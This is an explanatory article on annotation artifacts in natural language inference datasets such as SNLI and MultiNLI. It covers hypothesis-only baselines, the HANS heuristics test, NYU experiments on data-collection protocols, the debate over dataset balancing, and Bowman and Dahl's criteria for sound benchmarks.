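# Annotation artifacts and the repair of language-understanding benchmarks: work from NYU's Center for Data Science

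## 2018: labels that could be guessed from half of the input

An annotation artifact is a pattern that people unintentionally introduce when writing a dataset, and that lets a system find the right answer without the reasoning the dataset should test. In 2018 researchers found such patterns in the main datasets for natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral otherwise. The finding led to several years of work, much of it at New York University's Center for Data Science, on how to build better tests of language understanding.

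A benchmark measures performance on an abstract task like NLI using a fixed dataset and a metric, usually the share of labels a model gets right. The test examples usually come from the same distribution as the training examples, which is called IID ("independent and identically distributed") evaluation. A quirk of the training set therefore also appears in the test set, and a model can raise its score by exploiting it.

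Samuel Bowman led the work on the Stanford corpus, SNLI, while at Stanford, and presented it with Angeli and colleagues in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). About 2,500 online workers read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This yielded 570,152 pairs. At New York University, Williams, Nangia and Bowman used much the same method to build MultiNLI, which they presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres, including fiction and telephone calls. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

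Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues made the critique in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). Bowman was the only one of the six authors at NYU, where he worked in the Center for Data Science and the linguistics department. The others were at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Bowman had helped build both of the datasets under criticism.

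### A classifier that never saw the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, on only the hypotheses and their labels. If the labels depended on the relation between the two sentences, the classifier should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI. It scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, where always choosing the most common label scores about 35% on each. Two other classifiers, also without the premise, did about as well. The two MultiNLI scores are close, which shows that cues learned from five genres carried over to five others. The cues therefore have more to do with how people write hypotheses than with any one subject.

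To find the cues, the researchers computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\,p(class)}$$

The ratio compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. A score of zero means no association. Rare words can score high by accident, so the researchers first added 100 to every count ("add-100 smoothing") so that only frequent words could score high. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 105, 100 and 100 for the three labels, and its score stays close to zero.

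Entailed hypotheses tend to contain general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and vague quantities such as "some" and "at least". A worker whose caption mentions a guitar can write "instrument" and be sure of being right. Neutral hypotheses add details that the caption leaves open: adjectives ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("favorite") and reasons that begin with "because". Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" and "never", and "sleeping", which conflicts with nearly any activity. Mentions of cats also suggest contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. In an example from a poster by Gururangan and colleagues, three dogs racing on a track become three cats.

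None of these words is common. In SNLI, even the five words most tied to contradiction each appear in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues. Hypothesis length is another cue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have produced many entailments by cutting words from the caption. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of those with the other two labels.

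Gururangan and colleagues thought it likely that a worked example in the SNLI instructions had primed the writers to adopt these habits. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. The true sentence contains two of the telltale words for entailment and drops the number of dogs, and the possible one contains a purpose clause of the kind that marks neutral hypotheses. Priming is therefore a plausible explanation for entailment and neutral, though they did not test it by collecting hypotheses with a different example. It cannot explain the negations, because the false sentence has none. Negation also marks contradictions in MultiNLI, whose writers saw other examples, suited to each genre.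 Writers may have used negation simply because it is the quickest way to contradict a sentence.

Williams and colleagues, who built MultiNLI, had already noticed this cue. They found that 48% of the pairs with negation in their development set were contradictions, where an even split would give a third, and suggested that their baseline models might be picking up on this. They had not measured how well a model that ignored the premise could do using all such cues together.

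### The same result elsewhere

Two other groups reported the weakness in the same spring. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI. Some clues were as simple as the word "nobody", which appeared 52 times in their SNLI word counts, always in a contradiction. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request.

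Some correct guesses draw on knowledge about the world that a good reader also has, which is easier to defend than relying on words like "nobody" and "sleeping". One of the ten datasets asks about properties of the people and things in a sentence. There the hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences. It had learned, for example, that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues treated this as a different category of bias, since the knowledge is sound but such examples do not test inference from a premise.

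Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, got 63.3% on SNLI with a Naive Bayes model, which just multiplies the probabilities of single words. On SICK, an older NLI dataset, the same method scored 56.7%, exactly the score from always guessing the most common label. Both datasets draw on the same collection of photo captions, but workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while hand-crafted rules produced SICK's sentences. Tsuchiya suggested that this difference might be the cause. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't establish it, because SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, compared with about 549,000 in SNLI, and a classifier trained on so little data may miss cues that exist.

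### Easy and Hard examples

To test whether the leading NLI models at the time benefited from the artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. The Easy set held the examples that fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and the Hard set held the rest. They then trained three strong models on the full training data, with both sentences, and scored them on each set: the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN).

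| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The headline score is a weighted average of the Easy and Hard scores. About 67% of SNLI examples are Easy and 33% are Hard, so DIIN's figures combine as 0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 = 86.6, which matches the reported 86.5 apart from rounding. The average does not show that the model's error rate was four times as high on the Hard examples as on the Easy ones.

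After some initial experiments, Gururangan and colleagues doubted that deleting the Easy examples and training on the rest would work. If every contradiction containing "no" were deleted, the word would remain mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, and its presence would become a clue that the label is *not* contradiction. Deletion would also remove things a model should learn, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. Each contradiction containing "no" is valid on its own, and the problem is how unevenly the word is distributed across labels, so they favoured balancing such cues. They proposed varying the workers' prompts and training, or having a baseline system flag overused patterns. Researchers at NYU and elsewhere pursued similar ideas from 2020 on.

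### Do models that see both sentences guess?

The paper concluded that NLI models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The poster by Gururangan and colleagues made the stronger claim that the models "learn from lexical cues rather than entailment semantics". The Easy and Hard scores do not establish that claim. A model that used only the hypothesis would do badly on the Hard set, where fastText scores zero by construction and blind guessing scores about a third. DIIN scored 72.7% there, so it must have drawn a good deal from the premise.

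The drop from Easy to Hard also does not measure reliance on artifacts, because the Hard examples may differ in other ways, such as being harder for people as well as models or having disputable labels. When Bowman and colleagues had four further workers relabel part of SNLI, including all the test pairs, the majority overruled the writer's intended label in 6.8% of cases. The hypothesis in such a pair still has wording typical of the label its writer intended, so a hypothesis-only classifier will tend to predict that label, which counts as an error and puts the pair in the Hard set. If all of these pairs ended up there, they would make up about a fifth of it. Gururangan and colleagues did not report the actual share, but this upper limit is large enough that some of the 20-point drop could reflect contested labels.

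Tsuchiya tested this more directly by training two neural models on complete SNLI pairs, then replacing every word of the test premises with a symbol for "unknown word". On his own version of the Easy set, the models still scored 66.0% and 56.7%, where always choosing the most common label would give about 37%. On his Hard set, they fell to about a third. The models had clearly learned the link between hypothesis and label, but the test doesn't show whether they used it when a real premise was available. A premise made only of unknown words is nothing like the training data, and unusual inputs can cause unusual behaviour by themselves. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason to distrust tests that withhold part of the input from a model trained on all of it.

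A better design keeps a real premise but changes its content. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose test examples that simple classifiers had got right and that were therefore likely to contain artifacts. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, so the correct label is contradiction. The edited premise puts her in the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer both times.

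The model they tested was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, which scores 91% on the ordinary SNLI test. On the 300 edited SNLI pairs, 50 for each possible change of label, it mostly followed the new premise:

| Change of correct label | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|
| Contradiction to entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction to neutral | 78% |
| Neutral to contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment to neutral | 76% |
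| Entailment to contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral to entailment | 42% |

On another 300 examples from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, accuracy was about 75%. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that partial-input baselines (classifiers given only part of the input) are "agnostic warning signs". A high score shows that a model could ignore the premise, but not whether it does. The results support this conclusion, but they are also consistent with some influence from artifacts. The average over the six rows is 73%, well below 91%, and accuracy was low in the last row, where the model usually gave the wrong label after an edit made a neutral hypothesis true. Srikanth and Rudinger attributed some of the errors to artifacts that outweighed the premise.

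Elazar and colleagues, including Noah Smith, a co-author of the 2018 paper, automated the idea to cover ten datasets and four tasks. Their test swaps the premise for one picked at random from another example. The two sentences are then almost never related, so the right answer becomes neutral. The test counts how often a model that first answered entailment or contradiction changes its answer. They found that reliance on partial input depends mainly on the data. Some models keep their answer, and others trained on data with known artifacts do not. With GPT-3, a large language model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt, more examples raised accuracy on the test set but made the model less likely to change its answer after the swap.

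Swapping in a random premise is a crude test, though. The random premise usually shares hardly any content with the hypothesis, so a model could pass by checking whether the two sentences have words in common, which uses the premise but is not inference.

### Shortcuts that need both sentences

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect a shortcut that depends on comparing words across the two sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two datasets whose shortcuts also escape this check. For the first, they copied every SNLI example three times, once with each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier gets three identical hypotheses with three different labels and can do no better than chance, while a model given both sentences can read the answer from the premise. For the second,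 they put one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis, so that only the combination reveals the label. A classifier given either sentence alone fails on this dataset, but the dataset still does not test inference.

These datasets are artificial, but Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI itself. A hypothesis-only classifier built on the language model BERT scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", it correctly answered contradiction, apparently because children in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling. They regard the extra noun as useless to a human reader. That is fair for "camera" but less so for another example, in which the noun is "train" and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing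 with toys.

The most damaging evidence against the models came from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had picked up three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words.
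- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it.

MultiNLI's training set has far more examples that fit these rules than contradict them, which encourages models to learn the rules. The overlap rule fits 2,158 examples and fails on 261, and the constituent rule fits 1,004 and fails on 58. Yet the rules fail on simple sentences. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", even though every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

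McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 such pairs from templates, half consistent with the rules and half not, and called the set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). BERT, then a state-of-the-art model, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS it was at least 95% correct where the rules led to the right answer. Where they led to the wrong answer, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, though chance was 50%. Three older models did no better overall. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT almost always answered entailment.

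People also have some trouble with the unnatural template sentences in HANS. Online workers averaged 76% on it, against 92% for the same kind of workers on MultiNLI, though three trained linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The online workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was entailment or not, whereas the models' errors were concentrated in one of those two categories.

The cause lay largely in the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI's training set and retrained BERT, it answered nearly every HANS example correctly. Some of this improvement came from learning the templates. When they left certain sentence types out of the added data, BERT handled some of the missing types but scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypothesis followed from the premise. Adding the full set of examples raised BERT's MultiNLI accuracy only from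 84.1% to 84.4%, so that test alone could hardly distinguish the model that relied on the overlap rule from the one that had largely stopped relying on it.

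## From 2020: attempts to collect data without artifacts

Gururangan and colleagues had proposed changing the way people write hypotheses. In 2020 and 2021, Bowman and others at New York University tested such changes in four controlled experiments. Earlier comparisons, such as Tsuchiya's between SNLI and SICK, involved datasets that differed in several ways. The NYU researchers instead collected small datasets side by side, one by the usual method and the others with a deliberate change. The results differed depending on whether the datasets were used for training or testing.

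### Five ways to write a hypothesis

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had 19 professional annotators write 8,500 training examples under each of five protocols, using premises from Wikipedia. Bowman did this work while visiting Google, where his co-authors were based.

- **Base:** the writer reads a sentence and fills three empty boxes, one per label, as for MultiNLI.
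- **Paragraph:** the same, but the premise is a whole paragraph.
- **Edit premise:** each box already holds a copy of the premise, which the writer changes to fit the label.
- **Edit other:** each box holds a different Wikipedia sentence that resembles the premise.
- **Contrast:** the writer sees the premise and a similar sentence, and writes one hypothesis that is true only of the premise and one that is false only of the premise. There are no neutral examples.

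Bowman and colleagues expected editing to reduce typing and to produce three similar sentences per premise, leaving fewer cues to the label. Editing saved no time, since annotators took three to four minutes per prompt under every protocol, but it did remove cues. In the Base data, 231 of the 255 hypotheses with "never" were contradictions. In the Edit premise data, the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and no equally strong link replaced it.

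The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models learned more from the new data. They trained a pretrained model on one of the NLI sets, then trained copies of it on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They did this with RoBERTa and with XLNet, which has a different design.

| Training data | Hypothesis-only accuracy | SuperGLUE score, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE score, XLNet |
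|---|---|---|---|
| No NLI data | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Base | 57.9% | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edit premise | 40.4% | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edit other | 45.1% | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Contrast (two labels) | 56.9% | 69.2 | 66.3 |

Editing the premise removed roughly 70% of a hypothesis-only classifier's advantage over chance. Noisier labels cannot explain this, because accuracy with both sentences fell only from 84.8% to 82.9%. Any NLI data gave better SuperGLUE scores than none, but all four new protocols scored lower than the Base protocol. The order of the work should have favoured the new protocols, because the annotators worked on Base first, when they had received less feedback.

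The disadvantage is smaller than it appears from the RoBERTa column. Roughly a third to a half of Base's lead there comes from one task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Few of the models beat chance on it. With XLNet, Base leads by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. It is clearer that none of the four protocols improved on Base with either model.

Bowman and colleagues suggested that starting from an empty text box encourages the kind of creative writing that makes NLI data useful for pretraining, and that artifacts are "a tolerable side-effect of that creativity". They did not measure creativity, and one crude indicator, the number of words in a hypothesis that are not in the premise, gives the idea little support. Depending on the label, the average was 2.5 to 4.3 for hypotheses written by editing the premise and 2.3 to 4.5 for freely written ones.

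Another possible reason is that artifacts do little harm in this setting. A model that has linked "never" with contradiction goes on to train on a different task, where the link is useless and the model can unlearn it, so removing the cue gains little. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the new data was no better for NLI itself. On an expert-written diagnostic set, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model trained on Base scored 40.5, while those trained on the Paragraph data and the two edited sets scored between 31.7 and 35.5. A low hypothesis-only score means that one particular shortcut is weak, but the examples may still teach less about inference.

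### Pairing sentences that already exist

In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) tried collecting sentence pairs automatically, so that online workers only had to label them, not write them. One method searched news articles or Wikipedia for pairs of similar sentences. The other took loosely matched Wikipedia sentences in English and one of five other languages, and machine-translated the foreign sentence into English.

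Labelling pairs is cheaper than writing them, so the researchers compared the methods on equal budgets of $1,791 for each news dataset and $1,445 for each Wikipedia dataset. Each budget paid for about 3,000 written pairs or a little over 6,000 labelled ones, and having twice as many examples could have made up for somewhat lower quality.

RoBERTa generally did better after training on the two written datasets than on the three automatically paired ones. Across nine NLI test sets, it averaged 56.6% and 53.6% with the written datasets, 52.8% and 53.8% with the two similarity datasets, and 48.7% with the translated one. The gap was clearer on five SuperGLUE tasks, where the written datasets changed RoBERTa's average by +0.3 and −0.5 points compared with no NLI training, while the automatic ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.3. With BERT, an older and weaker model, all five datasets helped by about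 the same small amount, so the evidence against automatic pairing comes mainly from RoBERTa.

Automatic pairing weakened the link between negation and contradiction but strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. In the news pairs found by similarity, premise and hypothesis shared 47% of their distinct words when the label was entailment, and 22% to 23% otherwise. In the written news pairs, they shared 24% for entailment and 18% otherwise. The entailments that a similarity search finds are mostly near-copies, which encourages the word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues had found in models trained on MultiNLI. A hypothesis-only test can't detect this overlap, so it could make such data look cleaner than it is.

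### Experts who supervise the writers

In the next two experiments, people still wrote the examples, but with added supervision. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, ran three groups of 30 to 37 online workers in parallel for five weekly rounds. Each group produced 3,500 NLI examples per round. One group followed the same procedure as MultiNLI's writers. For the other two, linguists examined the data after each round and set new constraints for the next. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

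Some constraints were compulsory. The linguists computed which words were most associated with each label, as Gururangan and colleagues had done, and banned five to seven more of them each round. Other constraints were optional challenges, such as using none of the premise's content words, using only those words, or drawing on background knowledge, and carried a bonus of 5 to 10 cents.

By the end, a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 87% on the ordinary group's examples, 82% on those written under the linguists' constraints, and 84% on those from the chatroom group. In the first round, before the constraints were introduced, the scores were 84%, 82% and 86%, so the constraints don't explain all of the five-point gap between the first two groups. The gap grew because the ordinary data became easier for the model, while the score on the constrained data was still 82% at the end.

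Hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all three groups as training data accumulated, but less in the two with linguists, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Training on the constrained data did not improve performance on the MultiNLI genres held out for testing, or on ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool a model. Including the linguists' time, the constrained examples cost 31% more than ordinary ones. The chatroom raised the extra cost to 59% without measurable benefit.

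The lower scores do not clearly show that the test is better. Agreement between annotators was 0.71 for the ordinary data but 0.64 under the constraints, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Parrish and colleagues thought noise was unlikely to explain the lower scores, because they scored models only on examples whose label a majority of five people supported. But that majority could be as narrow as three to two, so some of the added difficulty may come from examples that people also dispute.

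Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, dealt with this problem directly. They used multiple-choice questions about a passage instead of NLI, because the best of four answers is easier to agree on than whether a sentence is neutral. They assigned online workers at random to four protocols and collected about 1,500 questions from each:

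- **Baseline:** workers simply wrote questions.
- **Justification:** they also explained the reasoning each question needed and what made it hard.
- **Expert:** they took a tutorial and went through three practice rounds. After each round, researchers graded the questions, sent feedback and kept the best 80% of the workers. About 20% of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round.
- **Crowd:** much the same, except that after the first practice round other workers did the grading.

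Ten more people answered each of about 500 questions per protocol, so that the researchers could compare people and models on the questions where everyone agreed. The table shows people's lead over each model on those questions, in percentage points. UnifiedQA is a model trained on 15 question-answering datasets.

| Protocol | Unanimous questions | Gap to RoBERTa | Gap to UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
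| Baseline | 340 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Justification | 307 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Crowd | 277 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Expert | 271 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Expert supervision roughly doubled the gap for both models. Written explanations did not help, perhaps because workers put little effort into them. In a sample of 100, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others. Grading by other workers was unreliable, with agreement of 0.33 among them compared with 0.65 among the experts. The expert-supervised questions were also harder to answer from only the passage and the answer choices, with accuracy falling from 69.9% to 52.0%.

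The doubling depends on the restriction to unanimous questions. Before that restriction, UnifiedQA trailed people by 3.3 points on the Baseline sample and 3.0 on the Expert sample. The error counts are also small. UnifiedQA made about 20 errors on the 271 Expert questions, where it scored 92.5%, and about 13 on the 340 Baseline questions. Because the Expert protocol combined training, feedback and selection, the trial cannot show which of them mattered. As in the NLI experiments, the harder data was not clearly better for training, though Nangia and colleagues warned that their datasets might be too small to reveal a difference. An Expert question cost $3.76 and a Baseline question $1.75, but most of the extra money went on training the workers, a cost that a larger dataset would spread over more questions.

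### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can now write such examples for far less than people charge. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three models write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions, using almost the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each set. An earlier version, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), lists the results. The last column is the share of 300 sampled pairs in which the researchers agreed with the intended label.

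| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only | BERT, hypothesis only | Labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's labels were about as accurate as the workers', but they could almost always be predicted from its hypotheses alone. Its hypotheses contain the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set of 133,629 pairs. The word "swimming" appears 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions. In the SNLI training set used for comparison, "sleeping" appears 1,747 times.

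GPT-4's habits resemble those of the human workers. Its entailed hypotheses use general words such as "person" and "outdoors", and its neutral ones add purposes and relationships. A BERT classifier trained only on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on other hypotheses by the workers, so GPT-4 had evidently followed many of the same strategies more consistently.

The set-up may be part of the cause. Each request was separate, so a model could not follow the advice in SNLI's instructions against reusing a sentence. Several give-away words, such as "There" and "Someone", came from the worked examples in the prompt. Gururangan and colleagues had suspected that SNLI's writers borrowed from their examples in much the same way. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and did not filter the output, whereas many builders of synthetic datasets do filter it. All three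 models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would do, but they show that replacing human writers with models does not by itself remove artifacts.

### Should artifacts be removed at all?

These experiments took it for granted that a cue in the hypothesis is a defect. The strictest version of that view is in Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argued that in a true test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. For every word $x_i$ and every label $y$ out of a set of $k$ labels, the data should satisfy

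$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{k}$$

Even the word "amazing" should be as common in negative film reviews as in positive ones. A competent reader knows that the word can follow "not" or be used sarcastically, and works out the meaning from the whole sentence.

Writers will not produce such data on their own. Gardner and colleagues modelled a writer's bias as a form of rejection. With two labels, suppose a person thinks of an example at random from balanced data. If it contains word $i$ and has the "wrong" label, the person discards it with probability $r_i$ and thinks of another. Among the examples that remain, the word's share with the favoured label is

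$$p(y=1 \mid x_i=1) = \frac{1}{2-r_i}$$

This share is one half with no bias, two thirds with $r_i = 0.5$, and 1 with $r_i = 1$. Collecting more data in the same way does not change the share, but it makes small biases statistically detectable. Suppose 37% of the SNLI hypotheses containing a certain word have the same label, instead of the one third expected without bias. The deviation is 0.8 standard errors after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, but 7.8 after 10,000, which is too large to be chance.

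With a strict version of this test, they found many more suspect words in SNLI than the 2018 analysis had, including "near" for the entailment label and "for" and "to" for the neutral label. These weak cues also affected a model trained on SNLI. When they showed it a single word, it gave the associated label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the most biased words than for the least biased. They conceded that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

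Their analysis also implies that edits made by hand to repair data should change the label about half the time. If every edit reverses the label, a word that survives can become a cue for the opposite label. Two existing sets of edited examples are consistent with this. The edits removed most of the single-word cues from a set of yes/no questions, where the typical word went with a changed label 43% of the time. They made no visible difference in a set of film reviews, where every edit reversed the label.

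In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) replied that balancing single words still leaves shortcuts, while balancing everything leaves nothing to learn. For example, a training set might label "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. A model can still memorize the pairs, and will then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would remove that shortcut, but in this example it would also leave nothing to learn. They left open whether a useful middle point exists.

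They also doubted that it would be worth finding. People usually like receiving gifts, for example, and a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume they do. Data balanced to hide such regularities would keep a model from learning them. They accepted that balancing removes some harmful cues, but they proposed richer contexts, models that can decline to answer or ask for clarification, and less reliance on large task-specific training sets.

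Another objection concerns the word "spurious". *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts the demand that single words be uninformative with an older, causal definition, on which a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, worked at NYU and turned the causal view into two measures. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if a feature were replaced by something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. In symbols, $L$ is an example's actual label, $L_{-}$ the label it would have without the feature, and $L_{+}$ the label it would have with it:

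$$\mathrm{PN} = p(L_{-} \neq y \mid \text{feature present},\ L = y)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = p(L_{+} = y \mid \text{feature absent},\ L \neq y)$$

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, and a model should ignore it. Negation in NLI often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Without the "not" in "The differential will not grow", nobody could tell whether the sentence contradicts its premise, but the "not" alone isn't enough to tell either. A model should therefore use negation, but only together with the rest of the input.

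Joshi and colleagues presented this as a disagreement with Gardner and colleagues, but both positions allow a balanced test to require a model to use negation. In the four-example set above, "not" predicts neither label by itself, yet removing its effect would change the meaning of every phrase that contains it. The two groups still disagree about whether training data should also hide how often words and labels go together in ordinary language. The NYU experiments give some support to treating test data and training data separately, since their most successful changes produced better tests but not better training data.

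The distinction also complicates tests of whether a model relies on a cue. If the cue is a director's name, researchers can swap the name and check that the answer stays the same. If the cue is negation or word overlap, changing it often should change the answer, so researchers need examples that keep the cue but have a different label, and these examples introduce new difficulties. A RoBERTa model correctly classified 56.2% of the high-overlap pairs without entailment in HANS, the template sentences by McCoy and colleagues, but 93.6% of similar pairs from MultiNLI. HANS requires knowledge of passives and of words like "probably", which are rare in such MultiNLI pairs, so its low scores do not measure only reliance on word overlap.

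Repairs to the training process face the same complication. Joshi and colleagues found that erasing an irrelevant feature from a model's internal representation is effective, but erasing a necessary one substantially lowers accuracy. A gentler approach keeps all the data but gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model can classify easily. In a small experiment on SNLI, reported in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) used this approach to reduce a model's agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier from 49.85% to 45.00%, while its accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%.

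## 2021: Bowman and Dahl's four criteria for a sound benchmark

By 2021, the main English-language benchmarks had almost no room left to measure progress. Models had approached or passed human scores on all nine tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that Bowman had helped build. GLUE's makers asked other researchers for harder tasks for its successor, SuperGLUE, but had to exclude most of the submissions because BERT already matched a majority vote of online workers on them. Newer models then caught up with human scores on the eight tasks that remained. Yet leading models still failed simple tests such as HANS, where BERT had wrongly applied the word-overlap rule.

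Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that models clearly had room to improve, but that nobody could be sure existing benchmarks would measure the improvement. They proposed that a benchmark should be a valid test of its task, have reliable labels, be large enough to detect real differences, and discourage harmful social biases. They knew of no benchmark for a difficult, broad task that met all four criteria. They also thought that ordinary IID tests could meet the criteria without using examples chosen because current models fail on them.

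Their argument depends on the difference between an abstract task and the benchmark that stands in for it. The Cosmos benchmark, for example, tests multiple-choice reading comprehension, but only on personal stories in English. Researchers have no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task, so they can only try to strengthen the connection between the two.

### Validity

On a valid benchmark, a significantly higher score is strong evidence of greater ability at the task. A clear gain should then also appear on any other sound test of the same task and kind of text. Bowman and Dahl knew of no simple check for this, but they gave three minimum conditions:

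- The examples reflect the full range of words and constructions that people use in that kind of text.
- There is a plausible way for them to test every language skill that the task needs.
- They are free enough of artifacts that a model cannot get close to human scores without those skills.

None of the usual sources of examples easily meets these conditions. Natural text rarely comes in pairs of premise and hypothesis. Questions people type into a real product reflect what they think it can answer. Experts can write examples on request, but not in large numbers, and they tend to write about the phenomena their field already studies. Online workers are cheaper and don't share that tendency, but they produce many repetitive, easy cases, as SNLI's writers did.

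Bowman and Dahl therefore suggested combining the two groups, with workers providing breadth and experts supervising them or filling the gaps. NYU's linguist-in-the-loop trial that year gave this idea only partial support, since the examples were harder for models but annotators agreed on them less.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raised the more basic objection that no dataset can measure a general ability such as "language understanding". They compared benchmarks like GLUE to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world and has one room for carrots and another for things found on a wall. In their view, such benchmarks are made of tasks that were easy to obtain, whereas a test of a general ability would choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. They did not object to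 benchmarks for narrow practical tasks such as speech recognition.

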